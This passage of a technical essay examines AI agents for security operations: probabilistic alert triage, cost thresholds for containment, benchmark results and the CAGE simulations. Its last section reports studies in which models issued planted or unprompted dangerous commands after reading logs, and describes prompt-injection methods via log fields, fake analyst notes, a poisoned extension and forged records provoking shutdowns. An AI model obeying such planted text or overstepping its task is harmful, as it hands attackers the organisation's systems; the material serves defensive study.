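Suppose that a thief makes one in every 1,000 sign-ins, so the odds of theft start at 1 to 999. Half of thieves' sign-ins come from a country new to the account, compared with 1% of legitimate ones. A sign-in from a new country therefore multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of theft from 0.1% to about 5%. The session then connects to the file server, which 40% of thieves and 1% of legitimate users do at that hour. This multiplies the odds by another 40 and raises the probability to 67%.

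The second ratio is right only if a legitimate user abroad is no more likely to open the file server at night than one at home. But a travelling accountant may well need her files at odd hours. If 10% of legitimate users abroad do this, the ratio falls to 4 and the probability to about 17%, so an agent that treats related clues as independent greatly overestimates the probability of an intrusion.

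A fuller version tracks several possible states over time. Let b(s) be the probability the agent assigns to state s, for example that the intruder controls the laptop but not the server. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new probability of each state s′ is

b′(s′) = k × P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all earlier states predicts where the attack could have moved. P(o | s′) corrects this prediction according to how well each state explains the observation, and k scales the results to add up to 1. The agent's estimate should therefore change even when no alert arrives. If an intruder probably held the laptop half an hour ago, the file server is now in more danger, because intruders tend to move to other machines.

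No agent can do the full calculation for a large network, because a thousand computers, each either clean or compromised, have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Practical designs therefore track a few hypotheses, and a language model may give a judgement with no explicit calculation. The formula is still useful for checking such judgements, especially about missing evidence. If a search would find traces of 90% of attacks and almost never returns a record when there is no attack, an empty result cuts the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were. If it would find traces of only 20%, the odds fall by about a fifth. If the sensor is off, an empty result doesn't change the odds.

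### Why most alerts are false

The starting odds matter so much because malicious events are rare. Suppose an organisation logs 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. An agent then investigates the alerts, keeping 95% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
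|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Alerts from the detector | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Alerts the agent keeps | 94 | about 200 | about 32% |

The detector therefore raises about 10,100 alerts, which the agent narrows to about 294, roughly a third of them real. Stefan Axelsson applied this argument, known as the base-rate fallacy, to intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) states that researchers still have no clear idea of how low a false-positive rate must be. In this example, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one harmless event in 100,000, for half of its alerts to be real.

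The term "false-positive rate" is confusing because it has two meanings. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines it as the probability of an alert when there is no intrusion, but SOC staff often use it for the share of alerts that are false. In this example, the first is 0.1% and the second is 99%. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for triage by several cooperating agents, cites studies that put the share of false alerts close to 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%, so the example is realistic for the noisier SOCs.

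The calculation assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the detector's, so that it discards 98% of false alerts whatever caused them. In practice, an event that misleads a statistical detector, such as the year-end audit that looks like theft, may also mislead a language model. If the agent kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 2%, about 1,000 would remain, and fewer than one in ten of the alerts it kept would be real.

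Even the better figure is poor for automatic containment. An agent that acted on every alert it kept would take about 200 wrong actions a day. A one-in-three chance of theft may justify ending the accountant's session, but it hardly justifies isolating the file server. For nine in ten of its actions to be correct, the agent would have to keep only 0.1% of false alerts, a twentyfold improvement. It would do somewhat better by grouping events into incidents, because 100 malicious events may all belong to one intrusion and many false alerts to one backup job.

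Making the detector stricter to reduce false alerts might also make it miss real attacks. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a detector of malicious commands raised far more false alerts than its developers had expected. They advise accepting those alerts for this reason, and because human analysts can sort through them. This advice is sensible for a detector that only informs people, but an agent that acts on alerts directly has no analyst to sort them.

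### How well language models triage alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested the step the investigating agent performs in the example. The researchers replayed four days of recorded telemetry and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. For each alert, the agent could search the surrounding records before dismissing it or escalating it to an analyst. The study compared five common ways of organising a language model's work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

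The simplest agent, which made at most three searches before deciding, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four chose each search based on the results of the last, took a majority vote over three investigations, or reviewed their own answers. All of them did worse, and one missed 70.2%.

Empty searches were a large part of the problem. The agent that chose its searches one at a time dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, and 30.3% when at least one returned records. It treated an empty result as proof of safety without checking whether the search could have found the attack. Self-review made the decisions worse overall. One agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, while another corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong, mostly by dismissing attacks it had first escalated.

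Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work between four components. The Strategist plans searches and proposes a verdict. The Executor runs the searches and is ordinary software with no language model. The Adversary challenges the verdict without seeing the Strategist's reasoning, and the Judge decides or asks for more evidence. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete search. AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

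Most of the improvement seems to come from how AIDA gathers evidence, not from the debate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist and Executor without the other two caught as many attacks as the full system, but made five false escalations instead of one. The full system used more than five times as much text per alert.

The test also covers a narrow range of attacks for its size. All but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and AIDA missed four of those five. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recorded attack with more varied methods. However, both recordings belong to the same family of datasets, and neither result shows how AIDA would perform on a real company's telemetry.

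Attack alerts made up 18% of the main test, compared with 1% in the base-rate example. If AIDA had the same error rates in that example, it would escalate about 96 real alerts and 117 false ones, so more than half of its escalations would still be wrong. The agents' errors also do not seem to be independent. All five original agents missed the same 26 attack alerts, whereas independent errors at their individual rates would have produced at most nine shared misses. The overlap is probably partly due to the agents sharing one model and one set of search tools, so asking the same model for a second opinion is a weak safeguard.

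Other models make the opposite error. Anand and colleagues tested five models on logs from a large US research dataset, and all five flagged every attack in the triage task. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless log portions (80%), and even GPT-5 flagged 12. The perfect detection rate means little, because flagging any portion of an attack's logs counted as a success. With three or more portions per attack, a model that flagged 80% of portions at random would find each attack at least 99% of the time. The models were particularly likely to flag odd file names and high volumes of activity, both of which are common in harmless administrative work.

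Other tests are much weaker. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect scores for a triage agent on six invented alerts, while simple rules missed one attack and so had a detection rate of 75%.

### How well they investigate

After triage, an investigation establishes what the attacker did. Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud systems and asked agents 589 questions about them. A typical question describes one alert and asks for an account or machine connected with another alert. The agent must query a database of 57 tables whose layout it does not know in advance. A correct answer scores 1, and an answer that contains only an intermediate finding gets partial credit.

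Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 0.606, roughly double the 0.293 of OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Agents whose database queries ran successfully scored much higher, and Wu and colleagues consider learning the layout of the tables the main difficulty. A common form would spare the agent that work, which is a reason to use one.

Agents also rely heavily on detectors. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, 0.213 with only the logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. The alerts-only score was higher partly because the questions came from the alerts.

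Results are far worse when a model has no alert or hint to start from. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of them in every category of attacker behaviour, and none did. Newer models will probably do better, but these results are so far below the pass mark that a language model should not be an organisation's only detector.

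The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a test from training exercises for junior analysts and found that many questions were worded as if an attack had happened. They replaced "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" with a question that first asked if there was evidence of a scan. Instructing an agent to find the attacker, rather than to check whether there is one, can introduce the same flaw.

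Models struggle to judge how far an attack has gone, even with linked evidence. Wang and colleagues gave eight models 216 sets of records in which host, application and network events were already joined. The models had to label each set as preparation, execution, result or "evidence insufficient". The best model was right 44.44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Two human reviewers, working separately, agreed on about 92% of the labels. Some of the models' correct answers also rested on faulty reasoning, which matters if a person approves containment after reading the agent's explanation.

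### Requirements for the sensing component

These results suggest five requirements for an architecture, each more specific than AICARA's:

- Coverage. For every important machine, account and service, the design should record which sources monitor it and which kinds of attacker behaviour they can reveal. An agent that starts from alerts, as AIDA does, never investigates an attack that the detectors missed.
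- Freshness. Each record needs the time of the event and the time it reached the agent, and links such as address assignments need an expiry time. AIDA takes 12.7 seconds per alert on average, almost half of the fastest breakout that CrowdStrike recorded, so telemetry that arrives a minute late has already used up the time for containment.
- Recorded origin. Each item should carry the name of its sensor, any conversion it has been through and a pointer to the raw record. The agent can then recognise that two alerts come from one log line and avoid counting them as separate evidence. A reviewer can check the agent's claims, and staff can withdraw conclusions that relied on a sensor an attacker has falsified.
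- Stated uncertainty. The agent should give a probability for each explanation and be free to answer that the evidence is insufficient. The number also needs checking against past outcomes. In one of AIDA's investigations, the Strategist was 95% confident that seven harmless mail logins were an attack, and the Judge had to overrule it.
- Detection of missing sensors. The agent should know how often each source normally reports and raise a fault when one goes quiet. It should also distinguish between a search that found nothing, a search that failed and a place that no sensor covers. AIDA's Executor already separates the first two, but Jajodia and colleagues assume that all the evidence is intact and available, which an attacker who deletes logs would make false. Developers can test this requirement by switching off a log source during an exercise. If the agent dismisses alerts from that part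 of the network as confidently as before, it has failed.

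## Choosing a response

Sensing gives the agent a probability that an intrusion is under way. In the accountant's case, it was about 5% after the sign-in and 17% or 67% after the connection to the server, depending on how travelling accountants normally behave. A probability of 17% can justify one response but not another, because responses differ greatly in how much harm they prevent and how much work they disrupt.

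### From a judgement to a plan

The agent first generates options. It could end the accountant's sessions, disable her account, isolate her laptop, cut off the server, search for more evidence or do nothing. The list includes doing nothing because the agent should choose another option only if it is better than not acting.

Next, the agent predicts what each option would do to the attacker and to the business. Disabling the accountant's account, for example, would also stop the overnight payment job.

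The agent then ranks the options, which requires a common unit for comparing cost, risk and speed. Money works reasonably well for a company but less well for a hospital or a vehicle in combat. Finally, the agent acts, gathers more evidence or waits.

### When acting pays

A simple rule covers the choice between one action and doing nothing. It uses four quantities:

- p, the probability that the intrusion is real
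- L, the loss if nobody contains it
- e, the fraction of that loss the action would prevent
- C, the cost of the action to the organisation's services, which it pays whether or not the intrusion is real

If the agent does nothing, the expected loss is pL. If it acts, the expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p × e × L > C, or p > C/(eL)

Suppose an uncontained intrusion would cost £500,000 and isolating the compromised machine would prevent 80% of that, or £400,000. Isolating a workstation costs £200 in lost work, so it pays when the probability that the workstation is compromised is above 200/400,000, or 0.05%. Isolating a payment server costs £100,000, so it pays only when that probability is above 25%.

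If the server in the accountant's case is the payment server, the sign-in alone justifies isolating her laptop, since 5% is a hundred times the threshold for doing so. The habits of travelling accountants then affect only the decision about the server, because 17% is below the server's threshold and 67% is above it. An agent should spend its effort on estimates that could change a decision.

If several actions are worth their cost, the best is the one with the highest peL − C. Suppose the intruder has already reached the payment server, so that isolating the laptop would now prevent only 30% of the loss, while isolating the server would still prevent 80%. Isolating the server would prevent £250,000 more of the loss than isolating the laptop but cost £99,800 more, so it is the better choice only if p is above about 40%. The 25% threshold is too low here because it compares isolating the server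 with doing nothing, rather than with the cheaper option of isolating the laptop.

### Checking first

The agent can also look for more evidence before acting. Suppose a search of the payment server's records would show for certain whether the session is malicious, but takes five minutes, during which e falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Compared with doing nothing, searching first and isolating the server only if the intrusion is real gains p × (£350,000 − £100,000), or £250,000p. Isolating it at once gains £400,000p − £100,000, which is more only when p is above two-thirds. Being able to search therefore raises the threshold for immediate isolation from 25% to 67%. For the workstation, acting at once beats searching whenever p is above about 0.4%, so the agent should rarely delay such a cheap action.

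A fast attacker changes this result. If e would fall to 0.2 during the search, isolating the server afterwards would prevent £100,000 of loss but also cost £100,000. The search then has no benefit, and the threshold returns to 25%. Waiting for a person's approval can reduce e in the same way. Real searches are also less conclusive than this one. Waiting without searching makes sense only if the evidence will arrive by itself and the delay will do little harm, for example if the accountant will be at her desk in ten minutes and can confirm the sign-in.

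### Where the rule fails

The costs are often unknown. If an outage of the payment server could cost from £20,000 to £200,000, the threshold could be from 5% to 50%. The agent cannot learn these figures from telemetry, so the owner of each service has to estimate them before an incident. Errors in the estimates matter less for cheap actions. Even if isolating a workstation cost ten times as much as expected, the threshold would be only 0.5%.

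Applying the rule to each alert separately can also cost far more than it saves. The detector in the base-rate example raised 10,100 alerts a day, about 1% of them real. Because 1% is above 0.05%, an agent following the rule would isolate a workstation for every alert. If each alert came from a different workstation and all the real alerts belonged to one intrusion, this would cost about £2 million a day and save only £400,000. The agent has to group alerts into incidents and count each possible loss once.

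The rule also considers one action at a time, although actions often depend on each other. Disabling one of an intruder's two stolen accounts may achieve little except to warn the intruder. A planner can handle this by valuing situations instead of single actions. If b is again the agent's set of probabilities for the possible states of the network, its value is

V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

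where r(b, a) is the expected immediate gain or loss from action a, b′ is the updated b and γ is the discount on later results. A search can be the best first action here, even though it contains nothing, because it leads to better-informed choices later. Like the full calculation of b, this one is too large for a real network, so practical planners approximate it.

Finally, the rule doesn't account for attackers manipulating p. An intruder who knows that the agent isolates the payment server at 25% can try to keep the visible evidence just below that level. Another attacker might fake signs of an intrusion so that the agent shuts down the server, costing the company £100,000 without a break-in. Kott and colleagues therefore call for adversarial reasoning, in which the agent considers how the enemy will respond to its plan. A developer could also have the agent take expensive actions only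 on evidence from several sources that are hard to fake together.

### Playbooks, learned policies and language-model planners

Whoever writes a playbook sets a threshold by choosing its conditions, usually without calculating it. Playbooks are the established way to automate containment. Rice, Park and Kwasinski note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that organisations already run playbooks that isolate or reinstall machines without human involvement, but they know of no policy learned by reinforcement learning that does so in production. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found no operational deployment of an autonomous cyber defence system.

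The rewards used to train a reinforcement-learning policy determine its thresholds for acting. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses a simulation in which the defender loses 1 point for isolating a computer and a further 10 if the computer is clean. The defender also loses 10 points when an attacker moves to another computer, and gains 15 for blocking the move. If isolation were certain to block the move, it would be the better choice when 35p > 11, where p is the probability that the computer is compromised. This gives a threshold of about 31%, leaving aside small recurring penalties and later stages of the attack. Halving the bonus for a blocked move would raise the threshold to 40%. A designer who picks round numbers for the rewards is therefore also deciding how readily the policy will interrupt services, and nobody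 can read the resulting threshold from the trained network. A company that wanted the policy to be more cautious about isolating computers during payroll week would probably have to retrain it or add a separate rule.

A language model can take the payroll run into account if someone mentions it in the text. But its threshold is just as hidden, and it may propose actions that do not exist or would not work. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) addresses the second problem by having the model simulate the recovery before acting and discarding invented actions. If the alerts that arrive differ from those it predicted, the agent stops following the plan, corrects its internal model of the network and plans again. This provides a way to revise a plan already under way, which AICARA lacks. However, the comparison reveals only mistakes that produce alerts, and a salary payment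 that silently fails may produce none.

The three methods can work together. A language model could propose actions and describe their likely effects, ordinary software could apply the threshold using costs set by each service's owners, and short playbooks could carry out the chosen actions. The company could then change C for one week without retraining anything.

### The CAGE Challenges

Much of the research on learned responses comes from the CAGE Challenges, four public contests that began between August 2021 and February 2024. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, organised them. Entrants trained defensive agents in a simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), one agent defended a small office network in the first two challenges, and several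 agents defended a network of drones in the third.

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning agent that lost an average of only 8.09 points in 100 steps against the scripted attacker it handled worst, in a game where the defender lost 10 points for every step an operational server was compromised. But *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the winner of the first challenge had trained one policy against each of two known attackers and a third to choose between those two policies. The contest then tested it against the same attackers, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do against a new one.

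TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* was much harder. It describes a military base with five defensive agents, each responsible for part of the network. Every zone has one to six servers and three to ten user computers, and the numbers change between episodes. Some agents can send each other messages, but only of eight bits. The attacker starts in an undefended contractor's network, so the defenders can never remove it completely.

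Simulated users work throughout each episode, and the defenders lose points when the users cannot do their jobs. They normally lose 1 point for failed work in an operational zone, but 10 when that zone's mission is active. Analysing a computer takes two time steps, removing malicious programs takes three, and restoring the computer to a clean state takes five, during which its user cannot work. The final score is the average over 100 episodes of 500 steps, and a perfect score would be zero.

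Rice and colleagues report that the best entry scored −113.81 and the second −118.46, compared with −6,592.68 for doing nothing. KEEP, the fifth of the 14 entries, scored −193.68. It matters more to later research than the four above it because its developers published their code and trained agent. The developers of H-MARL Expert, a defender released after the contest, also published theirs and reported a score of −129.53. All of these agents are clearly much better than no defence, but the smaller differences between them are harder to interpret.

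Chance explains some of the differences in score. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP repeatedly and found that its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the two leading entries varied as much, the 4.65 points between them would not show which was better. The simulator also deducts one point for each restoration, which the published reward tables omit. These deductions make up 41% of KEEP's loss and account for 40 of the 51 points by which H-MARL Expert beat KEEP in Rice and colleagues' runs. Much of the apparent difference in skill therefore comes from how often each agent restores computers.

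KEEP restored about 77 computers per episode, and the attacker was present on only 45.6% of them. Under the threshold rule, restoring on weak evidence can be reasonable if C is one point plus some lost work. But a company would probably switch off an agent that wiped more clean computers than infected ones.

Rice and colleagues also built a harsher attacker. It uses the same actions as the standard one but gains control faster, returns more often to computers it already holds and does damage more often. Against it, KEEP's average fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, so both losses grew about sixfold.

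Better information also helped far more against the harsher attacker. In one experiment, a supervising program that could see the true state of the network ordered KEEP to restore computers the attacker held. This gained about 12 points against the standard attacker, a gain barely distinguishable from zero, and about 625 against the harsher one. A test with a mild attacker can therefore make good sensing look unimportant.

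### Defending an unfamiliar network

A conventional learned policy has a fixed number of inputs and actions, so adding computers to the network can make it unusable. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) proposes TERLA, which aims to let one trained agent defend networks of different sizes without retraining. TERLA represents the network as a graph and compresses the graph into a summary. The size of the summary and the agent's set of actions stay the same however many computers the network has. TERLA's developers tested it on the fourth CAGE Challenge, not on a real network.

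Language models are an alternative because a developer can describe a new network to them in text. Doppalapudi and colleagues compared them with reinforcement learning on simulated networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 computers. They trained reinforcement-learning policies separately for each network but gave the language models no training for the task. Every five steps, a planner chose which part of the network to defend. At each step, an executor placed a decoy there, isolated a computer or did nothing.

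The first figure in each cell is the percentage of steps on which the attacker moved to another computer. The second is the percentage on which it disrupted its target service.

| Planner and executor | 15 computers | 100 computers | 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for both | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B plans, reinforcement learning executes | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
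| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B for both | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, did equally well on all three networks when it controlled both levels. Using it only as the planner helped much less, and on the smallest network made disruption far more common. On the largest network, three planners of very different sizes produced identical results with the learned executor, so a better planner did not make up for a weak executor. The planners may all have chosen the same parts of the network, or the executor may have used their choices poorly.

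Models trained for security work had mixed results. Trendyol-Cybersecurity-70B nearly matched Llama-3.3-70B on the smallest network but did little better than the learned policies on the largest. Foundation-Sec-8B, a smaller security model, kept disruption on the largest network to 0.85%, compared with 2.95% for a general model of the same size.

These results are promising for language models, but they don't show that reinforcement learning cannot scale. The learned policies did badly even on networks they had trained on, which may be due to their training. Doppalapudi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the two approaches equal data or computing power. They ran 20 episodes per setting from one random seed, against an attacker that always follows the same sequence of stages. They did not test a learned planner with a language-model executor, which would help separate the effects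 of the two roles.

The biggest weakness is that the reported results do not measure disruption caused by the defender. The simulation penalises isolating a clean computer, but the published rates cover only the attacker's successes and failures. An agent that isolated computers at the slightest suspicion could score excellently on all those rates. Before using such an agent, a company would want to know how many clean computers it had cut off and for how long.

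### From simulation to a live network

Rice and colleagues write that the evidence for learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can train an agent against real intrusions on a company's live systems. The most important assumptions are therefore untested outside a few field exercises.

An agent choosing a response also needs to account for orders still in progress. In the fourth CAGE Challenge, the simulator silently discards any order sent to an agent that is still carrying out an earlier one, but still deducts points if the discarded order was a restoration. KEEP's software checks whether each agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check, the score fell by about 100 points, almost entirely because of penalties for restorations that never happened. They also point to a language-model defender that Castro and colleagues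 tested in 2025. In one episode, about a fifth of its recorded decisions were to analyse a computer even though it had information that a decoy was still being placed. On a live network, a security tool might instead queue the second order, reject it or carry it out halfway through the first. An agent that has encountered only one of these behaviours may mishandle the others.

The disruption a response causes is also much simpler in simulation than in a real company. The CAGE missions make some zones more important at certain times, but their simulated users choose tasks at random. A real company has fixed deadlines, and meeting one may depend on an account that looks idle for the rest of the month.

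Even repeating the training can produce a different defender. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's published training program, then retrained KEEP from three random starting points. The three agents averaged about −190, −219 and −317 against the same attacker. A company that trained its own copy could get a much weaker agent than the published one, so it would have to test the copy it intended to use.

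One way to narrow the gap is a digital twin, a working copy of the organisation's network on which an agent can try a plan before using it. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) applies this idea to incident response. A twin could show that disabling the accountant's account stops the payment job, but only if the twin includes that job. Testing a plan on the twin also takes time, so it suits a decision about the payment server better than one about a laptop, which the agent should isolate at once.

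## What goes wrong when a defensive agent has broad privileges

The calculations for choosing a response assume that the agent pursues its owner's aims and that nobody has tampered with its data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC has issued guidance asking organisations to consider what would happen if an agent misunderstood its task, exceeded its scope or came under an attacker's influence. The NCSC warns that excessive privileges can quickly turn such a failure into a serious incident.

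These failures do damage in different ways. An attacker who manipulates an agent can use its privileges against whatever matters most. An honest error is untargeted, but it may occur on every computer that runs the same software. An agent that exceeds its scope is still doing its owner's task, but in ways the owner never permitted.

### Instructions planted in logs

Prompt injection is a particular problem for defensive agents because attackers write much of the evidence these agents read. A web server records the URL a visitor requests, and a sign-in system records the username someone types, even if both are nonsense. An attacker can therefore get text to the model without breaking into anything.

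Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often such text hides an attack. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, label log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial entries, with text planted in the 120 malicious ones. The model had no tools, so the text could distort only its labels, summaries and recommendations.

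Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. Text written to look like a note from security staff led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Text that imitated the end of the log and added a verdict distorted 96% of summaries. Most of those summaries left the attack out or played it down without calling it harmless, so a check for false "harmless" labels would miss nearly all of them.

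The strongest of the three defences was to tell the model that log fields were untrusted data and limit its answers to a few fixed options. This cut the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But the average includes kinds of attack text that hardly ever worked, and an attacker can stop using those. The success rate of the most effective kind for each job is a better measure of the risk.

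| Job | No defence: average | No defence: most effective text | Strongest defence: average | Strongest defence: most effective text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | 21% | 68% | 12% | 33% |
| Summarising | 38% | 96% | 16% | 38% |
| Recommending a response | 21% | 39% | 8% | 20% |

Hiding a whole intrusion is harder than hiding one log entry. If an intrusion produces five entries and each independently has a 33% chance of passing as harmless, all five will pass only about 0.4% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, though, because text that fools a model in one entry is likely to fool it in another.

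An agent with tools can take harmful actions as well as make wrong judgments. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models access to cloud logs and to tools for running commands, then planted 32 commands disguised as routine repair instructions or similar text. Some would have given an attacker more access, and others would have run the attacker's own program. The test system intercepted every command, so none ran. Each model saw each planted text five times. The table shows five of the eight models.

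| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued it when told only to report | Issued a dangerous command after reading harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 3.3 70B, the model most easily hijacked here, also kept attackers almost entirely in check in Doppalapudi and colleagues' simulated networks. A company choosing a model from that simulation alone would have picked it, so skill at defence and resistance to manipulation need separate tests.

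The zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less certain than it looks. Shah calculates from 160 trials that the true rate could be as high as 2.3%, but those trials were five repeats of 32 texts. GPT-4o resisted one text all five times and followed another all five times, which suggests that repeats add little information. If each text counts as one independent trial, the same method gives an upper limit of about 11%. Sonnet also issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the trials, although it had recognised the planted text in 72% of them.

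Commercial filters did not help much. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, though both detected the same texts when they were not in a log. Telling the model to only report was far more effective, as the table shows. That instruction would suit an agent that only triages alerts, but not one that has to act to contain intrusions.

### False telemetry, stolen credentials and corrupted suppliers

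An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it instructions, by deleting or falsifying records on a computer the attacker controls. This misleads playbooks and statistical detectors as easily as it does language models. Deletion alone may be enough, because an agent may treat an empty search result as proof of safety. One agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested did this.

Stolen credentials are worse, because the attacker no longer has to manipulate the model. An agent that isolates computers and disables accounts across a company needs credentials that work throughout it. Whoever steals them can use those powers directly, and the actions will appear in the logs as the agent's. Information Security Buzz describes a similar scenario from joint guidance by the UK, the US and three allies, in which an organisation gives an agent wide access to its finance, email and code systems and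 an attacker then misuses the agent's identity.

An attacker who hijacks an agent can steal its access, as a US government team showed in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then bypassed those protections by adding an attack that hijacked the AI model, and the combination worked about half the time. This could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. Testing the software and the model separately could have missed the combined attack.

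Attackers can also reach an agent through its suppliers. Shah cites a 2025 case in which an attacker planted code in an extension for Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant, instructing the AI to delete stored data, shut down cloud servers and remove user accounts. Amazon said at the time that a mistake in the code had stopped it from running. The same method could also work against a defensive agent, which depends on outside suppliers for its model, its tools and often its lists of known threats.

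According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), an attacker stole about $175,000 in May 2026 by manipulating Bankr, an assistant that carries out financial transactions on command. The attacker sent a digital token that activated extra permissions in Bankr. Bankr had the same combination of weaknesses as a defensive agent with broad privileges, because it accepted input from strangers and could do something valuable with it.

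### Separating reading from acting

The main defence against planted instructions is to divide the agent, so that the component that reads untrusted data cannot act and the component that acts never reads untrusted data. In the accountant's case, it could work like this:

1. A language model without tools reads the raw logs and fills in a fixed form: the kind of event, the account, the computers involved and the probability of theft.
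2. Ordinary software checks the form. It accepts only listed event types, numbers within range, and accounts and computers that exist. It replaces their names with internal reference numbers, since even a computer's name could contain planted text.
3. A separate component receives the checked form and chooses a response, using the costs that the company has set. A permission gate then checks the request.

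A planted order to delete the payment server's data has no effect here, because the reading model fills in a form that has no field for orders. The attacker can still influence what the model writes in the form, but cannot choose the command. In Shah's test, by contrast, a single model read the logs and issued the commands.

The software has to enforce the separation. Pandey and Bhujang found that marking log fields as untrusted lowered the average attack success rate only to 17.3%, because the model still read the planted text alongside its instructions. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs told Information Security Buzz that no prompt, however well written, can provide this protection. He advises developers to treat a model's output like input from an unknown user, and to halt the process when a check fails instead of logging a warning and continuing.

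Even with complete separation, attackers can still influence the agent's judgement. Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence limited the model to fixed answers, but false claims of authority still succeeded in 33% of labelling tests, compared with 15% when the researchers only marked the fields. The model reads the false claim before the limit takes effect, so the limit restricts what the model can write without correcting what it concludes.

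Pandey and Bhujang therefore suggest requiring a model to cite the fields that support a verdict that an entry is harmless, so that software can check the evidence before the agent recommends doing nothing. This would make attacks harder to hide, but it would also make the agent more likely to act, which helps an attacker who wants to provoke a shutdown. Their experiment did not test that risk, because they planted text only in malicious entries and never tried to make a harmless one look hostile.

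Separation also discards useful evidence. A help-desk message that the accountant is in Lisbon helps only if the form has a field for travel. Because every field must be defined in advance, a strict form loses some of the flexibility that justified using a language model. Adding a field for comments lets planted text through again.

Separation also doesn't help against false telemetry, which contains no instructions to filter out. A forged sign-in record, for example, fits the form. An attacker with stolen credentials bypasses the form altogether, and a corrupted supplier may control the component that acts.

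### Honest errors and provoked shutdowns

An agent can do serious damage even when nobody is attacking it. Shah also gave the models ten harmless logs, some of them reports of resolved incidents that listed repairs already made. Llama 3.3 70B issued a dangerous command in 44% of those trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Ten logs are too few for a reliable rate, and simple text patterns decided which commands counted as dangerous. Still, the results show that a model can resist most planted commands, as Opus did, and yet issue dangerous commands in response to harmless logs. Shah suggests that some models treat text about operations as instructions rather than information.

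An attacker can exploit a defensive agent's readiness to act. Account lockout is an old example of this problem. Many systems disable an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that person out by repeatedly entering wrong ones. The lockout works as designed, and the attacker never gets in. If a defensive agent can isolate servers, an attacker could similarly provoke it into cutting off whole servers instead of single accounts.

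The accountant's case shows that an attacker may need to forge only one record. In the simpler version of the calculation, the connection to the payment server alone raised the probability of theft from 5% to 67%, well above the 25% at which isolating the server is worth the cost. An attacker who forges a record of that connection can make the agent isolate the server, costing the company £100,000.

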